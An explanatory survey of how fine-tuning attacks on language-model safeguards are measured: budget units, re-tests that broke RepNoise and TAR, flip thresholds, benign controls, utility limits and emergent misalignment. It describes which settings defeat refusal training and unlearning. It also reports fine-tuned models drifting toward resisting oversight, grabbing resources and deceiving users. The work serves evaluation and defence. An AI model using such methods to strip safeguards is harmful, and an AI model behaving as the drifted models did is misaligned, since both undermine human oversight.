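# Fine-tuning attack budgets in AI safety evaluations: how hyperparameters and random seeds change them, and how to specify and compare them

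## What a fine-tuning attack budget is and why published budgets disagree

Developers train large language models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of them. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on new examples, can undo that work. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) can do it, and so can some customers of companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. The attack budget is everything an attacker may put into changing a model this way: data, training, compute, and the search for settings that work. Safety evaluators run these attacks themselves and report how much it took to undo the safeguards. A safe's burglary rating is a close everyday equivalent. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites the TL-15 label, which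 certifies that a safe can hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common tools.

The ratings for language models disagree. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research on models whose weights anyone can download. It found that researchers who propose a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while tests by other teams put the best resistance at only several hundred training steps. The best ordinary safety training failed within dozens of steps. Casper's November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, put resistance lower, at a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred at best.

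One side of that comparison is in examples and the other is in steps. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing how well models withstand such attacks, repeats the comparison with steps on both sides, which makes the gap look wider than the original wording supports. How much of the disagreement is real depends on what happens in a step.

### One step of fine-tuning

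A training example for a chat model is a prompt paired with the response that the trainer wants. In one step, the computer takes a small batch of examples and has the model predict each response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The loss measures how badly the predictions went: it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The computer then works out the gradient, which is, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. The step ends with a small move in the opposite direction:

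new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate, η, scales how much each training step changes the model's weights. Qi and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 steps when they re-ran attacks against one defence.

A schedule sets how the learning rate changes during the run. Many schedules begin with a warm-up, in which the rate climbs from near zero over the first steps (30 in one of those attacks, 100 in another), and then either hold it constant or let it decay, often along a cosine curve. The optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into a weight update. The formula above is the simplest such rule. Those attacks, like most fine-tuning today, used AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the update separately for each weight.

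Batch size is the number of examples used in one training step. If several processors share a step, or the trainer adds up gradients over several smaller batches before updating the weights, the effective batch size is the total number of examples across them. An epoch is one pass through the whole data set. The random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples, so two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights.

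In full fine-tuning every weight can move. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, the model computes with

W + (α/r)BA

where W stays fixed and only B and A change. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the LoRA rank, and α is a constant that scales the addition. For an illustrative matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers and LoRA about 131,000, or one for every 128. B usually starts at zero, so the model begins the attack unchanged, while A starts at random values, which gives the seed a second way to affect the result.

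The number of examples seen, counting repeats, is the number of steps multiplied by the effective batch size. A run of 1,000 steps with batches of 64 covers 64,000 examples, and one epoch over 10,000 examples in batches of 32 takes 313 steps. So "ten thousand examples" and "several hundred steps" can describe the same amount of training, and part of the gap between published budgets may come only from the difference in units. Units don't explain the whole gap, because other teams have re-run the original attacks in the original units and obtained different results.

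### Capabilities and propensities

Budgets also differ because some attacks target capabilities and others target propensities. A capability is something a model can do, such as answering expert questions about virology. A propensity is something a model tends to do when it could do otherwise, such as refusing a request, flattering the user, or keeping up a particular character. An attack on a suppressed capability has to make the model's knowledge usable again, while an attack on a propensity can leave that knowledge as it is and change only what the model does with it.

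Evaluators use different benchmarks for the two. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%. StrongREJECT scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and reasoning, and evaluators use it to check that an attacked model is still useful.

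The strongest evidence that the distinction matters comes from models that never learned the capability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering text on dual-use biology out of the training data. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. An attacker there has to teach the subject. (The protection covers only what the model holds in its weights: the same models could use hazardous information when somebody put it in the prompt.)

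Nobody has shown a comparable result for refusal. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering out an entire scientific field gives durable protection, but filtering for simpler propensities, such as toxicity or refusal, does not. One plausible reason is that a model that answers harmless questions already has most of what it needs to answer harmful ones. Readers can learn little from a budget without knowing the attack's target, because 500 steps would be a poor result for filtered biology but a rather good one for refusal.

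### RepNoise and TAR

Much of the dispute over claimed and re-tested budgets concerns two defences from 2024. RepNoise protects a propensity, and TAR mainly restricts a capability.

RepNoise works on a model's representations, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer as it reads a text. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, trained a model to minimise

(loss on harmless text) + a × (distance between harmful representations and random noise) − b × (loss on harmful text)

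where a and b are weightings. The first term preserves ordinary ability and the last makes the model bad at predicting harmful answers. The middle term is the new idea: if harmful text leaves only noise inside the model, a later attacker should find little to build on. The team defined resistance as the number of training steps an attacker needs to push a harmfulness score past a chosen threshold, which is a budget in all but name. In their tests on Llama-2-7B-chat, fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs raised the average score from 0.05 to at most 0.13, against 0.72 or more for the undefended model. They also warned that higher learning rates and more data could still defeat the method.

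TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) first scrambled the model's representations of hazardous text. Then, hundreds of times, they simulated a 64-step fine-tuning attack, measured the model's behavior along the way, and adjusted its pre-attack weights to make the same attack less effective. For hazardous knowledge, the aim was to keep the attacked model's predictions close to a uniform guess over all possible tokens. A second term in the loss partly protects ordinary ability, but accuracy on general-knowledge questions still fell from 67.3% to 54.9% in the biosecurity version.

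TAR protected against attacks on biosecurity knowledge better than attacks on refusal, as one would expect. In the 2024 version of the paper, average accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions was 31.3% after 28 different attacks, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. On refusal, the attacked TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. The two experiments used different attacks and different amounts of defensive training, so they don't cleanly compare capability with propensity.

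### Why re-tests found smaller budgets

In the 2024 version of the TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues then broke both TAR and RepNoise in several settings just by repeating the original attacks with five random seeds. Tamirisa and colleagues revised their paper in February 2025 and now claim in its abstract resistance to "hundreds of steps". They had found that a software library was overriding their seeds, so the test attacks used only data orders that had already appeared in the defence's training. After they fixed the error, protection was consistent for 500 steps and variable by 1,000. For TAR, at least, the developers' and outside testers' estimates are now close, at about the figure Casper and colleagues give.

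Published budgets also disagree because people summarise attack results differently. An average over 28 attacks describes a typical attacker, but an attacker needs only one attack that works, and two of those 28, both using parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA, broke TAR. Testers who look for the worst case find smaller budgets for the same model. Hossain and colleagues searched over settings for every attack and found at least one highly effective attack on each of 21 models.

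An evaluation can also stop fine-tuning too early. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied each of six defences to four models, then fine-tuned the results on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs (27,000 examples seen) at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

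The count of 72 out of 72 is less conclusive than it sounds because it includes rises of any size. One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low on one model at every checkpoint, and in some other runs harmfulness rose only as general ability fell. Even with these exceptions, Zloczower and colleagues' explanation seems right to me. The defender has to commit to a design before release, and the attacker chooses how long to train afterwards. If a defence is built and tested against a fixed amount of training, the test shows only that it withstands that amount.

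### What evaluators infer from a small budget

A few hundred examples contain very little information compared with the trillions of tokens a modern model was originally trained on. If they are enough to turn refusal into fluent compliance, the model probably already had most of what it needed to comply, and the attack removed a thin layer on top. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 study by Jain and others that describes fine-tuning as adding a "wrapper" to capabilities that stay in place underneath. Evaluators therefore treat a small budget as a sign that a safeguard is brittle.

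Some direct evidence supports this picture. Rosati and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless inputs using only a model's internal activations. Harmful fine-tuning did not make the classifier more accurate, which suggests that the attack used distinctions the model could already make. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on only 100 harmless examples, which restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. They got a similar result with TAR by training on biology text that TAR's designers had wanted the model to retain.

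When fine-tuning changes a model's character, a further inference is possible. Suppose 50 examples turn a candid model into one that deceives users on all sorts of subjects, including many that the examples never covered. So few examples could hardly have taught deception on every subject. It seems more likely that the model could already produce both patterns and that training changed which one it follows. Switchability is how little fine-tuning it takes to move a model from one pattern of behaviour to another. A brittle safeguard, by contrast, may fail without an equally broad new pattern replacing it.

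Fast recovery alone does not prove that the knowledge was still in the model. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives mathematical examples in which a model recovers a behaviour in a single step even though its representations carry no information about the correct answers. This result also undercuts the rationale for RepNoise, which relies on removing information to make recovery slow. The tests on harmless data are better evidence of whether the knowledge remained, because the attacker's examples contained none of the material that the model was supposed to have lost.

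## Stating who the attacker is and what the budget counts

An evaluator first has to decide whose budget to measure. People who fine-tune models differ in their aims and in how much control they have, so a safeguard that is adequate against one can be useless against another. Most evaluations concern a careless user, a customer of a hosted fine-tuning service, or someone who has the model's weights.

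### Careless users, hosted customers and weight holders

A careless user fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose, such as writing in a company's house style, and removes a safeguard by accident. Qi and colleagues call this the average-case safety problem, as opposed to the worst-case security problem, in which the developer tries to stop every adversary. Evaluators test for it by fine-tuning on harmless data. For example, Tamirisa and colleagues trained a TAR model on economics texts for two epochs. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions but only from 28.1% to 30.1% on hazardous biology. That result covers a narrow case, because Tamirisa and colleagues used a learning rate a tenth of the 2 × 10⁻⁵ common in their attacks, and Qi and colleagues undid TAR's protection at the higher rate with harmless biology text.

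Harmless data is useful to malicious people too. O'Brien and colleagues describe fine-tuning on it as an exceptionally easy attack, since the attacker doesn't have to find any text on the dangerous subject. They fine-tuned several models on Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, quickly lost its effect, while models trained without the filtered-out biology text showed no more knowledge of it than before.

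A hosted customer uploads examples and pays the provider to run the training. The provider keeps the weights, decides which settings the customer may change, and can reject the data or close the account. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) lists the power to cut off malicious users among the strengths of keeping a model behind an interface, but notes that this takes monitoring and considerable resources. An attacker using a hosted service therefore has to budget for the risk of detection as well as for training. An attacker with limited control over settings may still need only a small budget. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Qi and others in which ten examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5, a model available only through OpenAI's service.

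Someone who holds the weights can attack the model in almost any way, including by training all the weights or only a LoRA adapter, deleting some weights, using any optimizer, and going back to a clean copy after a failed attempt. This group includes everyone who downloads an open-weight model and anyone who obtains a leaked one. Henderson and colleagues point to Meta's first Llama model, which soon appeared on BitTorrent even though Meta gave it only to approved applicants. Because weights can leak, a developer that plans to keep its weights private may still have reason to test against this attacker. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 included no attacks on the weights, even though Meta was about to publish them.

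### A burglary rating as a model

The TL-15 rating for safes specifies the burglar's skill, tools and time, so a buyer can see that 15 minutes of resistance doesn't guarantee protection against a thief who has two hours. Qi and colleagues want claims about language models to be equally specific. A developer who makes a general claim of durability should test against every way of changing the weights or, if that isn't possible, state a narrower claim and search thoroughly for attacks within its scope.

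For fine-tuning, the tool list corresponds to the training methods, data sets and hyperparameters the attacker may use, and the 15 minutes corresponds to the amount of training. Published claims usually state the amount of training but are vaguer about the tools. The RepNoise paper reported resistance to 10,000 harmful examples, but its main tests covered learning rates only from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁵, and Qi and colleagues note that this range was not an explicit part of the threat model. The TAR paper gave little weight in its security claims to the LoRA attacks that broke its biosecurity safeguard. The safeguard failed if the tool list includes LoRA. Otherwise, the claim should state that LoRA is excluded, so that readers can judge how much a rating is worth without one of the cheapest and most popular ways to fine-tune.

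The comparison with safes does not hold for time limits. A fifteen-minute limit is meaningful for a burglar because someone may interrupt the burglary. Nobody interrupts an attacker who has a private copy of a model, and a failed attempt leaves the original file intact. Limiting the length of one run therefore does little to limit the attacker's total effort unless the evaluator also limits the number of trials. A trial is one complete attack run with one configuration and one seed.

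### Cost to the attacker as the goal of defence

Defenders have thought in terms of cost from early on. Henderson and colleagues proposed training a model so that adapting it to a harmful task would cost an attacker at least as much as starting from scratch. They defined the attacker's advantage in two ways. If examples are scarce, it is

(best score after training the released model on n examples) − (best score after training a randomly initialised model on the same n examples)

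If examples are plentiful, it is

(compute needed to reach score p from random weights) − (compute needed to reach score p from the released weights)

A defence succeeds completely when the advantage is zero or less. "Best" means the best result over all the training procedures the attacker can try. Henderson and colleagues treated the number of those procedures as a rough measure of the attacker's resources.

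They tested the idea on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. They wanted it to identify people's professions from short biographies but to be useless for identifying their gender. The simulated attacker had 50 trials to vary the learning rate, the batch size, the number of steps and the layers to freeze. At every data size, this attacker did about as well starting from random weights as from the protected model. They measured only how many examples the attacker needed and left compute to future work.

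Training a model that small from scratch takes little compute. For a modern language model, it means repeating the pretraining, and attack tests use far less compute than that. Even O'Brien and colleagues, whose attacks were unusually long, fine-tuned on only 305 million tokens after pretraining on 550 billion, or about one fine-tuning token for every 1,800 pretraining tokens. Tamirisa and colleagues use the compute needed to train from scratch as an upper limit on the attacker, because anyone willing to use a significant fraction of the pretraining compute could train an unprotected model instead. Within that limit, they suggest "reasonable compute limits", such as 500 steps. The 500-step limit is a choice, and most of the range between it and training from scratch remains untested.

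Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set a stricter standard a few months before some of them published RepNoise. Under their definition, a model has strong resistance only if it withstands an unlimited number of training steps. No experiment can establish that directly, because every test run is finite. Their other conditions are easier to test and cover things a step count leaves out. One is generalization, which requires the defence to work against attack samples the defender doesn't have. In the harder version, the attacker also uses a different kind of data, so a defender who trained against toxic text might face harmful questions and answers. Another is trainability, which requires the protected model to learn harmless tasks in about as many steps as the original. They made this condition optional but warned that without it, people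 with innocent purposes would have a reason to remove the defence.

### What each unit leaves out

Once the attacker is clear, the evaluator has to choose what to count. Simple arithmetic connects the common units:

examples seen = optimizer steps × effective batch size = unique examples × epochs

tokens = examples seen × average tokens per example

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

total compute = the sum over all trials

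**Unique examples** are the natural unit when good data is hard to get, as when someone has to write each harmful conversation by hand. But the number depends heavily on what counts as an example. O'Brien and colleagues count 24,453 documents in the biology text that accompanies the WMDP benchmark, but list their own attacks on it as using 80,000 unique examples, because they split the text into chunks of up to 2,048 tokens. Tamirisa and colleagues split the same text into chunks of at most 256 tokens and got 598,933 samples. The largest count is 24 times the smallest, but the token counts hardly differ. O'Brien and colleagues' figure works out to about 152 million tokens per pass, and Tamirisa and colleagues' chunks could hold at most 153 million.

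An attack may also use only part of its data set. A run of 500 steps with batches of 64 reads 32,000 examples, so it used at most 32,000 of those 598,933 samples.

The number of **examples seen** is a better measure of the amount of training, but it counts a repeated example the same as a new one and doesn't account for example length.

**Tokens** account for the length of examples. They are the most useful unit for attacks that train on running text such as scientific papers, where one example is an arbitrary slice of the text. They can mislead for chat data because many trainers compute the loss only on the response, so a long prompt adds tokens and compute without adding any text that the model is trained to produce. An evaluator who reports tokens should also report the number of response tokens separately.

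**Optimizer steps** don't account for learning rate or batch size, and a step with a batch of 128 uses 32 times as many examples as a step with a batch of 4. Even so, steps sometimes predict the result better than examples do. In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) attacked Llama 3.1 8B for 500 steps with batches of 8 and again with batches of 4, which halved the number of examples seen. The two attacks did about the same damage, with resistance scores of 0.314 for the larger batch and 0.292 for the smaller one. The score combines safety and general ability over the whole run. This is one comparison on one model, but it is a reason not to treat examples seen as the "true" unit and steps as a crude substitute.

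Che and colleagues count forward and backward passes through the model, which lets them compare fine-tuning with attacks that only search for prompts. They report 1 to 16 passes in each direction for their fine-tuning attacks, against at least 5,120 forward passes for one well-known prompt search. But the fine-tuning figures count optimizer steps, and one pass may process 64 examples. They warn that the number of passes doesn't consistently track the number of arithmetic operations.

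**Money** may be the unit a policymaker most wants, but a figure in money goes out of date fastest because it depends on the price of hardware that month. It is also easy to leave out the cost of collecting data and the wages of whoever gets the attack to work. All of these units describe a single run, so an attacker who keeps the best of 50 trials has used roughly 50 times what the winning run used.

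### Published attacks in common units

O'Brien and colleagues compared their attacks with ten earlier works that used fine-tuning to recover dual-use biology knowledge from models of at least one billion parameters. The ten are TAR, Qi and colleagues' re-tests, Che and colleagues' study, and experiments by Deeb and Roger (2024) and by Hu (2024), Sheshadri (2024), Łucki (2024), Fan (2025), Qian (2025) and Muhamed (2025), each with colleagues. For each work, O'Brien and colleagues list the largest number of unique examples, the largest batch and the largest number of steps. These maxima may come from different runs, so multiplying steps by batch size gives only an upper bound on the examples seen. The table below marks these bounds with "at most". The other rows use the settings of actual runs, except that the unique-example figures for TAR and for Qi and colleagues are also separate maxima.

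| Attacks | Unique examples | Steps | Batch size | Examples seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 8 | 4 | at most 32 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 2 | 20 | 2 | at most 40 |
| Fan and colleagues | 20 | 15 | 4 | at most 60 |
| Che and colleagues, shortest run | 64 | 1 | 64 | 64 |
| Che and colleagues, 16-step runs | 64 | 16 | 8 | 128 |
| Che and colleagues, 50-step runs | 400 | 50 | 8 | 400 |
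| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 | at most 3,000 |
| Dahlgren and Muhamed | – | 500 | 8 | 4,000 |
| Qian and colleagues | 735 | 1,470 | 4 | at most 5,880 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 1,570 | 4 | at most 6,280 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 1,273 | 398 | 32 | at most 12,736 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues, current version | 54,258 | 500 | 32, 64 or 128 | 16,000, 32,000 or 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues, attacks on TAR | 50,000 | 1,000 | 32 or 64 | 32,000 or 64,000 |
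| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |

The table shows how much training each team applied. Some of the attacks succeeded long before training ended, as O'Brien and colleagues note about Qi and colleagues' runs, so the last column does not rank the defences.

Converting steps to examples seen changes several comparisons. Tamirisa and colleagues now run their attacks for 500 steps and Qi and colleagues ran theirs for 1,000, but at the largest batch sizes both come to 64,000 examples seen.

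TamperTest and TAR show a larger discrepancy. Both attacked models for 500 steps on the WMDP biology text, with the same optimizer and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. TamperTest's run covers 4,000 examples of up to 2,048 tokens each, and the matching TAR run covers 32,000 of up to 256, so both use at most 8.2 million tokens. A reader who counted only examples would call TAR's test eight times as severe.

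O'Brien and colleagues also used that text and learning rate, but they trained for 20 times as many steps as TAR's run, on 5 times as many examples and about 37 times as many tokens. The size of the increase therefore depends on the unit. For biology papers, the token ratio is the most informative because it doesn't depend on how the text is split into examples.

The row for Che and colleagues needs more explanation, because their headline result is one of the smallest budgets in the literature. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, applied eight methods for unlearning dual-use biology, and then fine-tuned the results. Their abstract reports that fine-tuning can easily undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps, and the main text adds that every attack used at most 128 examples. The settings in their appendix don't quite match. The 16-step attacks used 64 unique examples, each seen twice,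 which accounts for the 128. Four other attacks used 400 examples and 25 or 50 steps. The main finding survives this, at least for most of the methods. In the shortest attack, a single step on 64 samples of non-hazardous biology text raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight. For the other two, it is less clear how much of the recovery needed the longer runs. (TAR resisted nearly all of the attacks, but the TAR model was barely fluent.)

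This kind of confusion carries over from one paper to another. The list by O'Brien and colleagues gives 128 unique examples, batches of 64 and 16 steps for Che and colleagues. Sixteen batches of 64 make 1,024 examples seen, eight times as many as any of the 16-step runs used. The row for TAR also combines settings from different attacks. Its 54,258 unique examples come from one data set, but its batches of 128 come from attacks that used another. That second data set had only 7,558 samples, and those attacks must have gone through it more than eight times.

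A reader can catch some errors by checking that steps × batch size equals unique examples × epochs. One of Che and colleagues' attacks fails this check. They list 400 examples, batches of 16, two epochs and 25 steps, but two epochs would take 50 steps, so one of the four numbers must be wrong. For Qian and colleagues, steps × batch size is exactly eight times the number of unique examples, and for Deeb and Roger it is exactly ten times, which suggests that each set of maxima describes one real run. This isn't proof, because the mistaken row for Che and colleagues also gives exactly eight.

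### Equal examples, unequal compute

The factor of 6 in the compute formula is a standard approximation. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, and it overstates the compute used by LoRA by roughly half, because LoRA doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights.

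Suppose, as an invented illustration, that an attack takes 1,350 examples of 500 tokens each, seen once. That makes 675,000 tokens. On a model with 8 billion parameters the cost is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 675,000 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations

and on a model with 70 billion parameters it is

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 675,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

If both models flip after 1,350 examples, they are equally resistant to an attacker limited by data. But the larger model is almost nine times as resistant to an attacker limited by compute, because the compute that flips the smaller model is enough to train the larger one on only about 154 examples.

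Whether the difference matters depends on how much compute attacks use in practice. By the same formula, one of O'Brien and colleagues' attacks took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 390 times the smaller illustrative run. They report a time of about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. If that is the time for one attack, it comes to 34 processor-hours, or roughly $100 at an illustrative price of $3 an hour. At the same speed, the 8-billion-parameter run would take one processor about five minutes and the 70-billion-parameter run about three-quarters of an hour, although the larger model may need several processors to fit in memory. Few attackers would find compute an obstacle for runs this short. Writing 1,350 good examples would be harder, so the number of unique examples is the better headline figure here. Compute starts to matter when the attack needs hundreds of millions of tokens,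 or when the attacker repeats a short run hundreds of times to find better settings.

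## Deciding when behaviour has flipped and how many examples it took

A count of fine-tuning examples means little unless the evaluator says what the model did afterwards that it would not do before. A flip is a change in behaviour that crosses a threshold fixed before the run, in a model that can still do useful work. The evaluator has to fix the threshold first because anyone who has seen the scores can usually find a cut-off that makes the model look fragile or robust.

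Whether behaviour has flipped, and after how many examples, also depends on the attack. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* defines resistance relative to a threshold and an attack protocol, which covers the weights the attacker trains, the optimizer, the rule for step sizes and any random sampling. If any of these changes, the earlier count no longer applies.

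### Choosing the score and the threshold

Some models score close to or above the threshold before anyone attacks them. Hossain and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-Instruct, as released, scored 0.64 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.31 for the base model. With a threshold of 0.6, the instruct model would count as flipped after zero examples. Evaluators should therefore score the model before attacking it and report that score alongside the threshold.

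Whether behaviour counts as flipped can also depend on the grader. Hossain and colleagues scored the same kinds of attack twice, once with GPT-4o-mini applying the StrongREJECT rubric and once with a small model fine-tuned to reproduce the rubric's overall scores. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks with the first grader and 0.65 with the second, so at a threshold of 0.7 its behaviour would count as flipped only with the first.

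An average across many behaviours can hide a flip in a few of them. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of misalignment, the overall score did not move, but two kinds (grabbing resources and resisting human oversight) shifted clearly. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two before collecting the reported results. Without new questions, choosing the two because they had moved would have exaggerated the effect.

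Each of Kaplan's two question sets has 180 prompts, made up of six paraphrases of each of 30 questions. A model that misbehaves on one paraphrase will probably misbehave on the others, so Kaplan treats the 30 questions as the independent units. Treating all 180 prompts as independent would make the margin of error too narrow.

The test questions should not appear in the attack data. Qi and colleagues found that 75.3% of the test items in the original RepNoise evaluation also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. A test with this overlap cannot separate a general change in behaviour from memory of particular questions. It is better to report two rates separately, an in-domain rate measured on new prompts of the kind the attacker trained on and an out-of-domain rate measured on other kinds of prompts. A claim that a few examples changed the model's behaviour as a whole depends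 on the out-of-domain rate.

### The benign control

Fine-tuning on almost anything changes a model somewhat, so the evaluator needs a control run that differs from the attack only in lacking harmful content. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,350 harmless passages from BookCorpus, searching the same range of settings as for the harmful attacks. The average StrongREJECT score was 0.35 after these benign runs and 0.85 after the malicious ones. A threshold of 0.6 would separate the two averages, but a threshold of 0.3 would count the benign fine-tuning as a successful attack.

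Kaplan varies the harmful share of the medical advice from none to all, so the experiment includes its own control. Comparing the other models with the one trained only on correct advice separates the effect of the harmful advice from that of medical fine-tuning itself. Kaplan also runs a null test by comparing two samples of answers from the same unmodified model. The difference should be zero, so its scatter shows how much apparent change comes from random variation in the answers and the grading.

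When a model appears not to have changed, the evaluator should state how large a change the test could have missed. If a model misbehaves on none of 100 independent prompts, its true misbehaviour rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). That may be far above any acceptable rate for a model that answers millions of requests.

### The utility constraint

Training a model hard enough to remove its refusals can also destroy much of its general capability. The damaged model may still agree to every harmful request and produce text that looks specific and confident to an automatic grader. The utility constraint limits how much general capability an attacked model may lose and still count as flipped.

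For the TamperBench toolkit, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for nearly every pairing of model and attack, discarded any trial in which accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by more than 10% relative to the unattacked model, and took the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest. When they instead took the most harmful trial regardless of accuracy, full fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, which is not far above guessing on questions with up to ten answer options. The rule would have excluded any Qwen3-8B trial that scored below about 53%. A model that scores 18% complies, but few people would get useful help from it.

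The 10% limit is arbitrary. Raising it to 20% increased the harmfulness scores again, with especially large jumps for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. The measurement is also coarse. Hossain and colleagues used 560 questions, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points for a model scoring near 50%, while a 10% relative drop from 50% is only 5 points. Some trials will be misclassified by chance, and a search that keeps the most harmful trial within the limit will tend to favour those that passed by luck. Evaluators can reduce this problem by retesting the winning model on questions not used in the selection.

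The choice of baseline matters as much as the percentage. The released TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. If the limit is a 10% drop from the released model, an attacked TAR model can score as low as 16%, while an attacked copy of the undefended model has to score at least 40%. I would report the drop from the released model to show how much capability the attack destroyed, and the drop from the undefended model to show whether the attacker ended up with a useful model.

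One benchmark can also miss most of the damage. Qi and colleagues tested the second TAR checkpoint on a wider range of tasks than its developers had. Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell about as much as the developers had reported, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. Hossain and colleagues had more reassuring results for MMLU-Pro. In the 28 cases where it dropped by at least 10%, their tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding usually did too (79% to 89% of the time, depending on the test). WMDP and a biology research benchmark were weak substitutes. These results make MMLU-Pro a reasonable first filter, but an evaluator should still test the winning model on the kind of task the attacker wants it for.

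Hossain and colleagues accept that preserving utility may not be necessary for every attack. Someone who wants help with a dangerous project needs a capable model, but a company whose customer-service model has started insulting people has a problem even if the model has also become worse at mathematics. The utility requirement should therefore depend on the threat, and for a careless user it may make more sense to report the loss of capability than to exclude the run. Results for small models need extra care, since a low harmfulness score may mean only that the model answers badly.

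### A new character or a damaged model

A model can also pass multiple-choice tests when its ordinary conversation has become incoherent. This matters most for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, leads to misbehaviour on unrelated subjects. The fine-tuning may switch the model to a malicious character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, looked for signs that it also damages the model's ability to keep any character at all.

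In one study, researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code and, as a control, on matched secure code with the same settings. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence.

| Model | Alignment: original | Secure code | Insecure code | Coherence: original | Secure code | Insecure code |
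|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 98.8 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 96.7 | 76.7 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.7 | 79.2 | 55.0 | 96.0 | 28.1 | 7.4 |

GPT-4o is the clearest case of a flip. Its alignment fell by about 25 points after fine-tuning on insecure code and not at all after secure code, and its answers stayed coherent. Both fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 answered most of the questions with computer code, and the grader could score only 18 of the insecure version's 240 responses. Costa and Vicente left the model out of their main analysis because the benign control had degraded almost as much. An evaluator who had trained only on insecure code might have reported a dramatic flip, since DeepSeek-V3.1 looks even worse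 than GPT-4o on alignment alone.

Qwen3-235B lies in between. Insecure code lowered its alignment more than secure code did, so the harmful content itself had an effect, but both versions were often incoherent. The average for Qwen3.5-397B after insecure code excludes 100 of the 240 responses because the grader returned no valid score for them. Evaluators should report how many answers were unscored, since the answers a grader can score may differ systematically from the rest.

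A utility constraint based on multiple-choice questions would not have caught this. On a sample of 228 MMLU questions, none of the four models in the main analysis showed a statistically detectable loss of accuracy after fine-tuning on insecure code. A better check is a coherence score on the same open-ended prompts used to measure the flip, with a minimum score set in advance.

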